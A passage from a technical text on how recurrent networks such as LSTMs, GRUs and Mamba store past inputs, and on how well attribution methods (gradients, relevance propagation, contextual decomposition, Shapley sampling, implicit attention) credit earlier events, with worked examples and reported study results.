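For 26 letters and a space, and an error rate of one in a hundred, $s^2$ is about 29, so a network with 1,000 units could hold about 35 letters. A tighter approximation in the same work gives about 44 letters.

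In this design nothing fades, so the first letter is as easy to read as the last. The price is that too many letters spoil all of them together. A network that has to run indefinitely needs to forget, which one can arrange by multiplying the state by some $\lambda$ below 1 at each step. Once the network has run for a long time, the gap for a symbol from $K$ steps ago is

$$s(K) = \lambda^K \sqrt{N(1-\lambda^2)}$$

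With 1,000 units and $\lambda = 0.9$, the gap is 13.8 for the latest symbol and 0.7 for one from 28 steps ago. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the gaps are 4.5 and 3.4. The same number of units can therefore hold a few recent events clearly or a longer span of events less clearly. Frady and colleagues find that squashing functions such as tanh cause much the same forgetting as a decay factor when their time scales match.

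Crosstalk reduces how much information a state can carry. A state that holds only one item can carry close to 1 bit per unit. In a network with 100 units, this drops to around 0.5 when two items share the state, and to about 0.2 when there are many. A better readout recovers part of the loss for short sequences of continuous values, as the query (1, −0.75) did above. These results are for random, untrained weights, and training can make a network store its inputs quite differently.

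### What a single unit means

Before looking inside trained networks, one has to decide what to look at. The obvious candidates are the units, but in a linear model the units are partly a matter of notation. Take any invertible matrix $P$ and define

$$h'_t = P h_t, \qquad A' = PAP^{-1}, \qquad B' = PB, \qquad C' = CP^{-1}$$

A change of basis gives the new model different weights and states, but its outputs are the same for every input sequence because each $P^{-1}$ cancels a $P$.

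Suppose the state is (4, 10), with the reading from hour 12 in the first unit and the reading from hour 13 in the second. Let $P$ replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference, so the state becomes (14, −6). An output that read the first unit can now add half of each number, $7 - 3 = 4$, so its value doesn't change. By the definition of diffuse memory, the original state keeps the two events separate and the new state blends them. All the measures of influence on the output are the same for both states, because they depend only on how inputs affect outputs.

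It therefore seems more useful to ask whether any basis separates the events than whether the units do. Such a basis exists for (14, −6) but not for the single number 2.8, because a change of basis can only rescale it.

In a network with tanh between its states, the choice of units is less arbitrary because tanh acts on each unit separately. A change of basis generally gives a network of a different form, unless it only reorders the units or flips their signs. The next layer can still use any combination of units, so an analyst who looks at one unit at a time may miss an event that is easy to find in a direction that combines several.

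### Looking inside trained networks

Ming and colleagues observe that almost every word changes almost every unit in this sense, though they don't give a count. They trained an LSTM with 600 cell entries per layer on a standard collection of English text and recorded how much each entry changed whenever a given word came up. The entries that responded most strongly to "he" also responded strongly to "she", while "for" had a very different profile. So words share units, and similar words share them in similar ways. The network may still be able to keep two words apart, since they may differ along some combination of the 600 entries. The response to a word also varied with the words before it, so the researchers averaged over many occurrences. That average describes the word's general effect, so it wouldn't answer a doctor's question about one particular hour.

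A more direct approach is to reconstruct past inputs from the state. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, did this with networks that predict text one character at a time. They froze each trained network, then trained a separate decoder for every layer and every delay. For example, one decoder predicted the character from two steps earlier, and another the character from three steps earlier. Recall declined steadily with distance but improved considerably when the state grew from 80 to 640 units. In four-layer networks, the decoders recovered less of the history from the upper layers than from the lower ones, and decoders twice as deep recovered less than 5% more. In a speech recognition network, by contrast, recall was better from the last layer of the audio encoder than from the first.

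Koppula and colleagues also compared how well a network retained each character with how well it predicted that character. The two were poorly correlated. One network retained "q" comparatively well but predicted it poorly, and it predicted "y" well despite a comparatively weak memory of it.

These decoders can overstate what the state holds, because English is predictable. If a decoder can recover "ueen" as the last few letters, it can infer the "q" before them even if the state has no trace of it. Successful decoding shows that the state contains enough information to infer the character, but not that it kept a record of that event. The decoders were also large, usually with at least as many parameters as the recurrent part of the network they examined.

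Random sequences avoid the guessing problem. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. They used the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM that has a single state vector. Networks of all sizes from 48 to 1,024 units learned the task, with accuracies between 95% and 100%.

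To find where the state stored each symbol, the researchers altered the state instead of decoding it. They searched for a rotation of the state (a change of basis) in which each coordinate belonged to at most one position in the sequence. They then ran the network on two sequences, copied the coordinates for some positions from the second sequence's final state into the first's, and let the network continue. If those coordinates held the symbols at those positions, the network should repeat the first sequence with only those symbols replaced by the ones from the second.

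A second search allowed for coordinates that held pairs of neighbouring symbols. A third method, described below, assumed that the network marks position by magnitude. The shares of correct outputs after each kind of intervention were:

| Units | One set of coordinates per symbol | One set per neighbouring pair | Position by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
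| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks learn to give each position its own part of the state, in effect using groups of units as slots. At each step, the gates of some units close sharply and those units keep their current values, so different units freeze at different positions.

The smallest networks don't have room for separate storage, which Csordás and colleagues calculate would require about 300 distinguishable directions in a space of 64 dimensions. Instead, these networks gradually close all their gates together, so each new symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its magnitude indicates its position.

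Decimal notation works in a similar way. We can store the digits 4, 7 and 2 in one number by adding them at the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which gives 4.72. The largest part gives the 4, and subtracting it leaves 0.72, whose largest part gives the 7. The GRU does roughly this when it repeats a sequence. Its output layer picks out the strongest symbol, the network receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from the state, and the next symbol becomes the strongest. We can recover each event, even though they all share the same numbers, because the inputs come from a short list and the scales are far enough apart. The inputs behind 2.8 could be any numbers, so we could not recover them.

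In the networks with 64 units, probes designed to read the whole sequence from the state at once failed, including nonlinear ones. A probe that extracted the symbols one at a time recovered 98%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that an event has left no trace in the state.

Interventions based on magnitude also work on the large networks, so their success alone doesn't show which method a network uses. The case that the small networks use magnitude also depends on the failure of the other two searches and the pattern of the gates. Csordás and colleagues note that storage by magnitude only suits reading in order or in reverse order, and say they don't know whether it occurs in networks trained on realistic tasks.

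Even so, the results weaken the first premise of the argument for explicit memory, that a fixed-size state blends past events, because a trained network with a large enough state may not blend them at all.

### Interference and compression in recent models

Two studies from 2026 examine larger matrix states, the kind that recent language models use. They test whether a model can still use an early event, but they don't measure attribution.

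Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested seven recurrent layers, each with a state of 1,024 numbers. Each model read a table of key-value pairs, then supplied the values for some of the keys. With 8 pairs, six of the seven layers had perfect accuracy. With 32 pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.98. Much of the difference came from a small filter that mixes each token with the three before it and adds nothing to the state. The filter raised one layer's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98, though the gain shrank to about 0.13 after they tuned the learning rates. It probably helps because it lets the layer combine a key with the value next to it before writing to the state.

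Another test checked whether the answers came from the table. After the values were shuffled among the keys, the model still gave the old value 3.7% of the time for the best layer. This is about the rate of guessing, so the model's output followed the stored pair.

The second task had only 4 pairs, followed by a long run of distracting tokens and then the question. Every recurrent layer failed, with all 45 trials scoring between 0.014 and 0.023, where chance was 0.019. Boesch and Wee attribute this to interference. They argue that the model gets only one training signal per sequence, at the very end, so it never learns to keep the distractors out of the state, and they overwhelm the four pairs. Decay can't easily explain the failure, because it should do more damage over longer distances, and results were as bad with 64 tokens as with 256. Capacity can't easily explain it either, because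 the best of these layers had handled 32 pairs with a state of the same size.

They then varied the distance between table and question during training, without changing the architecture. Seven of 10 training runs exceeded an accuracy of 0.8, compared with 1 of 10 when they kept the distance fixed and asked more questions per sequence. The best runs reached 1.00, which rules out the size of the state as the obstacle, at least at this length. Interference is still not established as the cause, because they inferred it from the pattern of failures and did not measure it in the state. A model that had never learned to look anything up would also score at chance. One could check for interference by writing out the state as a sum and comparing the distractors' terms with those of the four pairs. The experiments are also very small, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

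*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) examines what a state must keep before it is clear which information will be needed. The model reads 16 input-output examples for each of several functions, where each function is an 8-by-8 matrix. It later sees a few more examples from one of the functions and must identify that function and apply it to a new input. A state of about 3,000 numbers was enough for one function, but reaching the same error with three functions required about 3 million.

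Three such matrices contain only 192 numbers, far too few to explain the size of the state required. That requirement reflects what a trained model achieves in a single pass, and a better way of storing the functions may exist. About 3,000 numbers were enough to recognise the right function among three almost perfectly, but keeping all three precisely enough to use any of them took more.

Pari and colleagues therefore kept the raw tokens and let the model reread some of them once it was clear which function it needed. When they specified during training which function to reread, a model with 111,000 numbers in its state had a lower error than a single-pass model with 3.1 million. In a separate comparison, a model that learned on its own which 21 tokens to reread had an average error of 0.005. The single-pass model's median error was 0.017, and one bad run made its average higher. Rereading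 allows a smaller state, but the stored tokens take up more space as the sequence grows.

The stored tokens are separate records, but the model computes its answer from the blended state. Rereading a token writes it into the state a second time. The token then affects the answer through two terms, one written before the model could determine which function it needed and one written after. Any measure of the token's influence has to include both.

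## Attribution through gated, nonlinear recurrence

If we froze the gates of an LSTM at the values they took for one patient, its cell would be a linear recurrence, and we could write its content as a sum over the hours:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot i_t \odot z_t$$

Each term is what was written to the cell at one hour, scaled down by every later forget gate. But the gates and the candidate $z_t$ also depend on earlier hours, and hour 12's term does not include its effect on how much of another hour's contribution survives. Attribution methods for gated networks differ mainly in how they handle influence that passes through a gate.

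### The gradient from the last output to an early input

Sensitivity involves no such choice, because the chain rule follows every route. Take a cell that holds a single number. The network carries the pair $s_t = (c_t, h_t)$ from one step to the next, so for an early input $x_t$

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{T-1}}{\partial s_{T-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}$$

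Each step back in time adds one factor to the product. Within a step, the old content of the cell affects the new content directly, at the rate $f_t$. The old output also affects it, through the gates and the candidate, at the rate

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = c_{t-1}\, f_t(1-f_t)\,u_f + z_t\, i_t(1-i_t)\,u_i + i_t(1-z_t^2)\,u_z$$

where $u_f$, $u_i$ and $u_z$ are the weights from the previous output to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. The first two terms are small when the gates are close to 0 or 1, and the third is small when the input gate is nearly closed or the candidate is close to 1 or −1. If we ignore everything that passes through the old output, only the direct route through the cell is left:

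$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} \approx o_T\,(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\,\Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The gradient therefore shrinks roughly with the product of the forget gates.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this effect vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. A saliency map gives the size of the gradient for every feature at every step. The product in their formula shrinks much faster, because it includes the output gate at every step as well as the forget gate. With an output gate of 0.5 and forget gates of 0.99, the product over the 28 hours after hour 12 would be less than 3 billionths instead of about 0.75. But content on the direct route stays inside the cell, so the output gate applies only once, at the end.

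A small gradient can be correct. The same product of forget gates measures how much of hour 12's content is left, so if the network has forgotten 95% of it, hour 12's attribution should probably be small. The gradient misleads when something other than forgetting makes it small. Suppose a very low reading at hour 12 drives the candidate to tanh(5), or about 0.9999. The slope of tanh there is about 0.0002, so the gradient is close to zero even if every forget gate stays at 1. Without the reading, the candidate might have been 0, so the gradient can miss a large effect.

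The gradient doesn't always vanish over moderate distances. In *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, Madsen (2019) trained networks to suggest the whole word a user is typing, and coloured the earlier characters by the size of the gradient. When the user had typed only the first letter of "schools", the LSTM's gradient reached back over almost the whole sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct. Madsen concludes that this LSTM can memorise over long distances without understanding the context. However, Madsen took the gradient of the score for the correct word, which the network hadn't suggested, so we can't tell from the colours what led to the wrong suggestions.

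### Dividing a product between a gate and a signal

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. At a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input receives credit in proportion to its own term:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

In practice, one adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Credit passes unchanged through functions of a single number, such as tanh. The shares add up to the output, except for what the constant and the bias terms absorb. The procedure takes one forward run and one backward run, whereas removing each of forty hours in turn takes forty extra runs.

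An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, and a product, unlike a sum, has no separate terms to credit. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman et al., 2019) compares proposed rules for dividing the credit. In the earlier example, event A stored 4, event B set the gate to 0.5 and the output was 2. One rule gives all the credit to the signal, so A gets 2 and B gets 0. Another gives half to each, so both get 1. A third divides the credit in proportion to the two values, so A gets $4/4.5$ of the 2, or 1.78, and B gets 0.22.

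The proportional rule seems hard to defend, since it adds two quantities that the network multiplies. If the network stored A as 400 and a later weight divided by 100, the output would still be 2, but B's share would fall from 0.22 to about 0.002. The rule also divides by zero when the signal is −0.5 and the gate is 0.5, though a variant avoids this by using absolute values. The argument for giving the signal all the credit is that a gate controls the flow of information and is not itself information. This amounts to freezing the gates, as in the sum at the start. That is reasonable for a gate that hardly varies, but not when the event of interest opened the gate.

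Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed for LSTMs, keeps interactions separate. One picks a phrase, or a run of hours, and splits the cell and the output at every step into two parts:

$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone and the $\gamma$ parts involve anything else. To carry the split through a tanh, the method averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as the Shapley value does. For two parts,

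$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

It then multiplies out each gate and signal. Products of two parts from the phrase go to $\beta$, and mixed products go to $\gamma$.

If B's gate in the example is a forget gate whose whole value is due to B, the product of 4 and 0.5 is mixed. A and B each get 0 alone, and only the phrase that contains both gets 2. If the gate is an output gate, A gets the full 2, because Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate. They found that splitting it didn't improve their results.

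The table adds a simpler method, gradient times input, which multiplies each input's sensitivity by its value.

| Method | Event A (stores 4) | Event B (sets gate to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 2 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, half each | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| Contextual decomposition, output gate | 2 | 0 |
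| Contextual decomposition, forget gate | 0 | 0 |

Murdoch and colleagues tested their method on reviews. In "used to be my favorite", their method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also compared the scores of single words with the coefficients of a simple linear model that ignores word order. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the rest. The correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness, as Arras and colleagues object, because an LSTM can use the order and context that the linear model ignores. A method could get a lower correlation for correctly reporting that the LSTM treats "favorite" differently after "used to be". *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on contextual decomposition,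 notes that the decomposition is an approximation and can't give a word's exact effect on the prediction.

Shapley sampling estimates the Shapley values from some of the possible arrival orders, chosen at random. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it needs no rule for gates. With forty hours of data, a hundred random orders take about 4,000 runs of the network. TimeSHAP, a version for recurrent models, can treat whole time steps as the players and merge the oldest steps into one player when their joint effect is small. Merging hours 1 to 20 would leave 21 players, with about 2 million subsets instead of a trillion. But the doctor would then get one number for all twenty hours, and if hour 12 raised the score and hour 15 lowered it by the same amount, the block could look unimportant.

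### Networks that add and subtract

To compare these methods with a known answer, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, $n_a$ and $n_b$. Each step has two entries, one of which is zero. At steps $a$ and $b$, the number is in the first entry, which marks it as one to use. At every other step, the second entry holds a random number that the network should ignore. The correct output is $n_a + n_b$ for addition and $n_a - n_b$ for subtraction.

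They trained 50 networks per task until the error was very small. Each network had one memory cell and 17 parameters, which leaves little room for unexpected solutions. A good attribution should rise with $n_a$ in both tasks, rise with $n_b in addition and fall with $n_b$ in subtraction. It should also assign almost nothing to the other steps. The table shows the attribution's average correlation with $n_a$ and $n_b$, and the share of attribution that went to the two marked steps. Occlusion means replacing a step with zeros.

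| Method | Addition: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979, −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990, −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Relevance, all to the signal | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.9% | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Relevance, half each | 0.290, 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077, −0.289 | 42.3% |
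| Relevance, in proportion | 0.008, 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031, −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.9% | −0.259, −0.500 | 49.4% |

Four methods pass the addition test, but only gradient times input and the all-to-signal rule pass the subtraction test. Subtraction is harder because the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are close to their limits, where splitting them into parts becomes inaccurate.

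They suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and mishandle inputs where one is missing. A step with two zeros never occurred in training either, which may explain why blanking the irrelevant steps changed the output so much. Occlusion correctly measured how the network responds to a blank step, but we can learn little from that about how the network subtracts.

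*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a companion chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), reports that the all-to-signal rule does worse on these tasks as the network gains memory cells, though the chapter gives no figures. This is probably because larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers. A 64-cell network used in an intensive care unit would have far more opportunity to do this.

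The chapter also describes a game that closely resembles the example of A and B. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but the coins count only once it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the total reward learned to use the moneybag to open an input gate and then count the coins. In the example shown, the all-to-signal rule, which did best at arithmetic, credited the coins and gave the moneybag nothing, although the reward would have been zero without the moneybag. The half-each and proportional rules did worst at arithmetic but detected the moneybag.

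The ranking changes again on real text. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, starting with the words each method rated highest. They scaled the loss in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and the best form of occlusion scores 100. The all-to-signal rule scored 97 and contextual decomposition 92, but gradient times input, which had passed the subtraction test, scored only 66. The half-each rule scored −3. The test favours occlusion because both work by removing words. Still, the all-to-signal rule did well on both the arithmetic and the reviews, and others have adopted it. For example, *XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2020) uses it to explain an LSTM's predictions of the next step in a business process. The moneybag example is a reason for analysts to be careful about concluding that an earlier step with no credit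 had no influence.

Another option is to simplify the LSTM so that there is less to divide. Arras and colleagues propose versions that fix the forget gate at 1, and let the current input reach the cell only through the candidate, which no longer depends on the network's previous output. Nothing then fades, and each step's direct contribution to the cell is well defined. They expect that such a network could solve many of the same problems, possibly with more memory cells. (Researchers have also adapted relevance propagation to Mamba, whose recurrence is linear to begin with.)

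### Does saliency vanish in trained networks?

Ismail and colleagues tested their claim on artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. They filled each sequence with random noise, then added 1 to a block of entries if the sequence belonged to one class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the other. The block lay in roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The network classified the sequence after the final step.

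They then measured how well each saliency map $R$ overlapped with the sample, using

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

Each pair in the table gives the network's accuracy and then the overlap.

| Model | Early signal | Middle signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.013 |
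| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100.0%, 0.001 | 100.0%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with mean pooling | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100.0%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0%, 0.103 | 100.0%, 0.124 | 100.0%, 0.110 |

They conclude that an LSTM's saliency can't reliably detect important features at arbitrary times, but the case with the early signal doesn't support this. With two classes, guessing gives 50%, so an LSTM with 53.4% accuracy had learned almost nothing from the early block, and a map that leaves the block empty may be right. The same objection applies to three other datasets, in which the block moved around or had several parts. The LSTM's overlap was 0.000 on all three, but its accuracy was only 49% to 52%.

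With the signal in the middle, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate, so it must have used the block, but the overlap was still 0.000. A sample map for this dataset shows importance only in the last few steps, which contained only noise.

Even here the overlap score is less clear than the map itself, because it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position. A map that marked exactly the right entries with very small values would still score close to 0. The formula also counts the noise in the sample, so even an ideal map would score well below 1. For example, the LSTM with max pooling, whose classifier uses the largest value that each unit reached at any step, was almost perfectly accurate for all three positions, but its overlap was 0.002 for both the early and late signals. Distance can't explain this score, because it was just as low when the signal was close to the end.

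A test on brain scans seems more convincing. Networks were trained to identify the task a person was performing from scans that covered the task and then a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period held no useful information. Yet it contained more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient entries. Removing the top 10% of entries on the LSTM's own saliency map lowered its accuracy by only 2%, while removing the top 10% on the map of the network with input-cell attention lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM evidently depended more on those entries than on the ones its own gradients ranked highest.

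### Letting the cell read all stored inputs

Input-cell attention is the repair that Ismail and colleagues propose. At each step, the network keeps all inputs so far as the rows of a matrix $X_t$ and computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains weights for the past inputs, and these weights add up to 1. The LSTM cell receives the weighted averages in $M_t$ instead of the current input alone. In the experiments, the researchers also averaged the rows of $M_t$ to keep the input small. At step 100, the gradient can reach step 10 directly through $A_{100}$, without passing through 90 forget gates. When the researchers allowed this attention only in the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but eventually vanished too.

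Attention gives the network an explicit memory with one record per input, which it reads softly. The overlap rises from 0.000 to 0.124 for the middle signal. But the new map explains a new network, so the doctor can't use it to learn what the original LSTM did with hour 12. The two networks may well use the past differently, and for the early signal they clearly do, since accuracy rose from 53.4% to 100%. The attention helped the network learn from early inputs, which is arguably a more important gain than a better map.

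The network also has a recurrent state, which carries earlier averages forward. The attention weights at step 100 therefore don't reflect all of an early input's influence, though the gradient includes the part they leave out.

### Broader tests on time series

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) later avoided the problem with the early signal by reporting only models with more than 95% accuracy. It tested ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley sampling, on four kinds of network: a plain LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a convolutional network for sequences and a Transformer. The 70 artificial datasets each had 50 features and 50 time steps. To test an attribution, Ismail and colleagues replaced the entries it ranked highest with fresh noise from the known distribution,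 which kept the sequences realistic, and measured the loss in accuracy.

For the LSTM, no method was clearly better than a random ranking. This is stronger evidence for the worry about recurrent networks than the 2019 experiment, because it covers many methods and only accurate models. Across all networks, architecture mattered more than method. The methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within a step, and they often marked every feature in an important step. This would matter less to the doctor if she only wants to know which hour to look at.

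Ismail and colleagues also found that a large loss of accuracy doesn't prove that an attribution is right. The methods that caused the steepest losses mostly had the lowest precision and recall when compared with the known signal. Removing one of several redundant entries may also change nothing, so a small loss doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong.

The remedy in the 2020 benchmark has two stages. It first blanks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For the steps that changed the map most, it then blanks the features one at a time, measures the change again, and multiplies the two scores. In the convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for a signal in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. These gains are modest for the amount of computation required. With 40 hourly steps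 and 20 features at each step, the method could need 840 extra maps for a single alarm.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) tested a change in training on the same benchmark. The saliency maps improved for the LSTM with input-cell attention and for the convolutional network, but Transformers had the worst maps. A Transformer keeps a separate record of every step, so this result counts against the idea that separate records are enough to restore attribution. At least for gradient-based maps, how the network processes the records after reading them seems to matter too.

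Newer tests have mostly tried to improve the known answer against which attributions are scored. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a signal to a background series, records the signal's location, and scores how well an attribution finds it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scores attributions against the signal's location and also by the effect of altering the inputs, to investigate why an attribution method can appear to work better for one class than another.

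A network may use only part of the signal, even when we know where the signal is. If the signal lasts ten steps and the network needs only the first three, a faithful attribution would mark those three and be penalized for missing the other seven. *TimeSliver* (2026) adds a test that retrains networks on only the time points that an attribution ranks highest. This shows whether those points contain enough information to classify the series, but the retrained networks may use them differently than the original network did.

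*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the right answer as the change in the model's output when one alters part of the input, such as a run of neighbouring time steps. This keeps the test about the model, but it also makes the counterfactual effect correct by definition, including the zeros it gives to redundant events.

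## Exact weights on past inputs in linear recurrences

In an LSTM, the input at an early hour can affect all the later gates. Mamba's recurrent layer instead computes its coefficients at each step from the layer's input at that step alone. Within the layer, the input at hour 12 can change how much of the existing memory the layer keeps at that hour, but it can't affect the coefficients at hour 13. This makes the unrolled sum much easier to interpret, and researchers have used the sum to draw attention maps for models without attention.

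### Deriving the weights

A Mamba layer processes many channels in parallel, each a stream of single numbers. For one channel that starts with an empty state, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence as one does with fixed coefficients, except that each step now has its own $A$ and $B$. After three steps the state is

$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

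Since the output is $y_i = C_i h_i$, it is a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ are the layer's implicit attention. $B_j$ sets how strongly the layer writes input $j$ to its state, each $A_k$ sets how much of that input remains after a later step $k$, and $C_i$ sets how output $i$ depends on what remains.

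Suppose the state is a single number, the inputs are 4, 1 and 2, $A_2$ is 0.5, $A_3$ is 0.9 and every $B$ and $C$ is 1. The weights on the three inputs at step 3 are 0.45, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its input gives the terms 1.8, 0.9 and 2, which add up to the output of 4.7. The first input has half the weight of the second but contributes twice as much, so a map that shows only weights can rank the inputs' contributions incorrectly.

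In Mamba, each channel's state has several entries. They don't mix, because $A_t$ is diagonal, so the weight on a past input is a sum with one product per entry. Mamba also uses a single step size to control both how much of the state it keeps and how strongly it writes the input. It computes this positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input, sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned negative number for each entry, and multiplies the write coefficient by $\Delta_t$. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and writes the input twenty times as strongly.

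Unlike a Transformer's attention weights, these weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. They also depend on all the inputs between $j$ and $i$, so two inputs with the same content can get very different weights if the layer discarded much of its state between them.

### Where the exactness ends

For one channel of one layer, the weighted sum of past inputs equals the output exactly when the coefficients are held at the values they took on this sequence. However, the terms may not show how the output would change if an input changed. For example, $x^2$ is exactly $x$ times $x$, with the first $x$ as the coefficient, but doubling $x$ quadruples the result. In state space models with fixed coefficients, each term also equals the effect of removing its input. This isn't true in Mamba, because removing an input changes the coefficients that the layer computed from it.

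The recurrence is also only one part of a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and a nonlinear activation function called SiLU transforms the result. If the convolution covers four steps, the $x_{12}$ in the sum already combines the inputs from hours 9 to 12. After the recurrence, a gate computed from the current token multiplies the output.

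Each Mamba channel has a separate set of weights for each entry of its state. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba vision model with 384 channels per layer to a Transformer with 3 attention heads, and estimate that Mamba has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a Transformer. They average over the channels to get one map per layer, so weights of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another average to 0, even if the two channels affect the prediction in quite different ways.

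To combine the layers, they borrow a heuristic from work on Transformers called attention rollout:

$$\rho = \prod_{\lambda} \Big(I + \operatorname{mean}_d\, \tilde\alpha^{\lambda,d}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde\alpha^{\lambda,d}$ is the matrix of weights for channel $d$ in layer $\lambda$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that carries each token past the layer unchanged. The product can give weight to routes that don't exist. Suppose two layers have two channels each and nothing passes between the channels. On the route from hour 12 to the output, the first layer has weights 1 and 0 in the two channels, and the second has 0 and 1. Nothing gets through both layers, but each layer's average weight is 0.5, so rollout gives the route a weight of 0.25.

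### A positive contribution with a negative effect

When coefficients depend on the inputs, an event's contribution and its counterfactual effect can have opposite signs. For instance, in the example with two keys, event 1 stored 10 under the key (1, 0), event 2 stored 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), and looking up the first key returned 13.

The delta rule, which layers such as DeltaNet use, reduces this interference by first subtracting what the state already returns for the new key:

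$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\, k_t^\top (v_t - k_t S_{t-1}) = (I - \beta\, k_t^\top k_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta\, k_t^\top v_t$$

$\beta$ is the write strength. At full strength ($\beta = 1$), querying the state with the new key returns exactly the new value. The right-hand side is a linear recurrence with $A_t = I - \beta\, k_t^\top k_t$, so the coefficient on the old state depends on the new event's key.

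After event 1 the state is (10, 0). The second key would retrieve 6 from it, 1 more than the value to be stored, so the layer subtracts the second key once, which gives (9.4, −0.8). Looking up the second key now returns the correct value, 5, and looking up the first returns 9.4. In the unrolled sum, $A_2$ turns event 1's (10, 0) into (6.4, −4.8), and event 2 adds (3, 4). The 9.4 therefore consists of 6.4 from event 1 and 3.0 from event 2. But if we delete event 2, the first key returns 10, so event 2 lowers the output by 0.6 even though its contribution to the sum is positive.

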